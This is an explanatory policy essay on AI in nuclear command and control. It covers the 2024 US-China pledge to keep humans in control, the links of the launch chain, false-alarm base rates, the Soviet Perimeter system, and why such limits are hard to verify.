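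A government could vote against this text without supporting machine control. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that the three Western governments objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits. The Trump administration was also wary of international rules in general. It opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it feared "a global governance regime", according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

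Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. The resolution mentions promises by China, the United States, France and Britain to maintain human control, but none by Russia. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, but the dialogue would be the kind of forum Russia said it wanted.

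Countries without nuclear weapons have kept calling for full human control over them. In December 2026, 75 states that reject the weapons did so at a conference, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

### The rest of the chain

A leader's decision is one link in nuclear command and control. The table shows the whole chain and gives examples, mostly from the United States, of where AI is in use or under discussion.

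| Link | What happens | AI in use or proposed | Does the 2024 sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars look for launches | Processing images and signals, spotting faulty sensors | No |
| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack | Filtering out false missile tracks, combining data from many sources | No |
| Options | Staff give the leader possible responses | Planning, war games, analysis of intelligence | No |
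| Authorisation | The leader decides | No serious proposal | Yes |
| Transmission | Officers check the order and pass it on | Protecting networks from hackers | Unclear |
| Launch | Crews carry out the order | Predicting which missile parts will fail | Unclear |

Suppose software collected the sensor data, concluded that an attack had begun, chose three responses and gave the president ten minutes to pick one. The president would still make the decision, so the United States would have kept its promise to China. But everything the president knew about the attack would have come from the software, and waiting might not have been among the options. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives a similar example to show how little keeping a human "in the loop" guarantees.

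Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, worries most about influences that a leader cannot see. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) points out that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and control, and that many ordinary intelligence and weapons systems feed information into them. A chatbot's mistake in an ordinary intelligence report could therefore reach someone planning a nuclear response. A chatbot's mistake has already nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

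It is hard to establish how much AI these systems already contain. Sarah Mineiro, a defence consultant, said in January 2025 that American missile-warning systems already used AI. That September, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command and control. The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

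Some of this disagreement is about what counts as AI. Mineiro used a legal definition that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals people set, which includes a lot of fairly old software. If American experts cannot agree on whether American warning systems contain AI, American and Chinese negotiators would struggle to write a rule against it.

### Would AI make warnings safer?

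Mineiro argued in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) for using AI almost everywhere in nuclear command and control, but not to release nuclear weapons without human supervision. A long-range missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, so any minutes software saves in processing data would give the president longer to think. Similarly, McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to say that nuclear command and control should contain no AI, because AI will greatly improve early warning. He would draw the line at the president's decision.

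*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss.

Paul Scharre, Mineiro's opponent in the debate, thought AI far too unreliable for nuclear decision-making, even with a person in the loop. He recalled that in 2003 the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while people were nominally in control. He also described how, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real surprise attack would involve far more than five, and that the new warning system might be faulty, so he correctly reported a malfunction.

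AI has improved a great deal since that debate, which weakens Scharre's claim that it cannot adapt to new situations. His point about training data still holds, because nobody has records of a large nuclear attack that software could learn from or that engineers could use to test it.

Most alarms from even very accurate attack-detection software would be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the software examines 1,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. On average, it will raise one false alarm every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the software is certain to detect it, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. An officer told that the software is 99.99% accurate might wrongly assume that almost all of its alarms are real.

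A second sensor would help a lot. If it wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 100, an alarm from both would be real about half the time. But this works only if the two sensors err independently. Software that merges data from all the sensors could make one mistake look like agreement among several sensors.

A false alarm in November 1979 shows why the source of the data matters. Someone had loaded a training tape into an American warning computer by mistake, and the computer reported a massive attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that AI in charge of combining the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. That is too pessimistic, because officers found the error partly by checking with the radars and satellites directly, and software with its own connection to those sensors could have done the same.

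McGuire's line is the easiest to state and probably the easiest to keep. Shanahan agrees that people must keep launch authority, but he considers a ban on automating it relatively easy and thinks a thorough study might justify prohibiting other uses of AI too. He seems right that most of the danger lies in those other uses, since a president who believes a false warning can start a nuclear war even if no machine has the authority to launch.

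### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further towards automatic retaliation than any other state is known to have gone. Its system, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order a response. Former Soviet officers have described roughly how it would work:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the general staff switches the system on.
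2. Sensors look for light, radiation and shock waves from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the leadership.
4. If it detects explosions and cannot reach anyone, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decide to retaliate, special rockets take off and broadcast launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

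The fourth step is the most uncertain. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, said that the people in the bunker would decide whether to launch. Some other former officials described a launch without any human involvement. Perimeter would satisfy a promise of human control if Yarynich was right, although the humans would be junior officers cut off from any government. If the other officials were right, it would break the promise without using anything we would now call AI.

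Even less is known about the system today. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online argument with Trump in 2025. Both men had reason to make it sound formidable, and neither explained what role people play in it.

Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow in any case can wait to see whether a warning is real. ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview with Vaddi and McGuire lists as one of its topics why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

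### Could inspectors look inside?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that inspections could not verify a limit on AI in nuclear command and control. Satellites cannot see AI or other military software, and a determined state could disguise the software's purpose even from inspectors who read the code. Inspectors would also have many systems to check. Mineiro counted more than 200 Pentagon programmes in American nuclear command and control, from radios to satellites.

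Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than size. A rival who learned how American software separates real missiles from false tracks could design a missile to look like a false track, and one who learned how a launch order travels could plan to block it. Deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after an attack, so full access might make a first strike more tempting, which would be a worse danger than the one inspectors came to check for.

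Outsiders can learn a little about whether people carry out the final step of a launch. Missile crews need housing, training and transport to their posts, and foreign intelligence services might notice if a country stopped providing these. If the crews remained, that would be some evidence that people still take part in a launch, but it would not show whether they may refuse an order or where the order came from. Insiders can reveal more, as Yarynich did, but he spoke about Perimeter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

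### Self-interest in place of inspection

If a leader would rather keep the nuclear decision than give it to a machine, they gain nothing by breaking a promise to keep AI out of it, so the promise should hold even if nobody could detect a breach. American nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Handing the decision to software would risk a launch that the president had not ordered.

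But a leader's interests can change. Soviet leaders saw a benefit in partial automation because they feared dying before they could respond. Shanahan warns that AI may become good at finding mobile launchers and missile submarines, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. China might have more reason to worry than the United States or Russia, since it has a little over 600 warheads and they are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). If Chinese leaders came to doubt that enough of their weapons would survive, they might find a faster and more automatic response more appealing. Progress in AI could therefore weaken leaders' self-interested reasons for keeping the promise.

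### What a state can do by itself

A fail-safe review is a government's own search for ways that accident, error or sabotage could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022. Shanahan's proposed studies would apply the same idea to AI. Officials would trace how AI in nuclear systems, and in the ordinary systems around them, might affect a nuclear decision. They would rank these influences by likelihood and danger, and experts would try to make the systems fail.

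*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* offers some criteria for such a review. AI is less risky where mistakes have small consequences, where people have time to check its output and can tell whether it is right, and where they can isolate the system if it fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets these criteria fairly well, while deciding within minutes whether an attack has begun meets almost none of them.

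The United States would benefit from a review even if China did nothing, because the United States would be less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. The review would do less to reassure China, since most of the findings would have to stay secret. Announcing that it had taken place would do little to persuade China, because the United States could say so whatever its intentions. Publicly withdrawing an expensive system because of the findings would be more convincing.

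Governments could also tell each other what their promises mean. Vaddi thinks the 2024 statement would have real effect only if each side understood how the other is integrating AI into its military, which is a well-kept secret. Officials could begin with questions about doctrine, such as whether human control includes the assessment of warnings, who takes over if the leaders are dead, and whether a launch crew may refuse an order it believes a machine produced. Nobody could verify the answers, but a government that refused to answer the first question would at least have shown that its promise does not cover the assessment of warnings.

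More exact declarations would leave less room for misunderstanding. A state could declare that no software, whether or not it is called AI, may turn a warning into a launch order unless a person acts. This would cover an automatic version of Perimeter, which the Chinese wording of 2024 might not. A state could also declare that its leaders will always receive at least one warning that has not passed through the same software as the others. It could make either promise without revealing how its sensors work, and would have its own reasons to comply.

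### A model or an exception?

Biden and Xi could make their promise without verification because neither gave up anything he wanted. Insisting on inspections would probably have prevented it, since neither military would have opened its nuclear command system to the other. The American side also wanted a first point of agreement with China, which rarely discusses nuclear policy. Washington and Moscow successfully withdrew nuclear cruise missiles from ships without inspectors under similar conditions in the early 1990s, when both had already lost interest in the weapons.

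The promise is therefore a reasonable model for other limits that states would observe anyway, but a poor one for human approval of drone strikes, because an army whose radio links are jammed gains a great deal by letting its drones attack without permission. Early warning falls between the two. A government has a strong reason to test its warning software honestly, since a false alarm could destroy the country, but it may rush the software into service if it believes its rival's will be faster.
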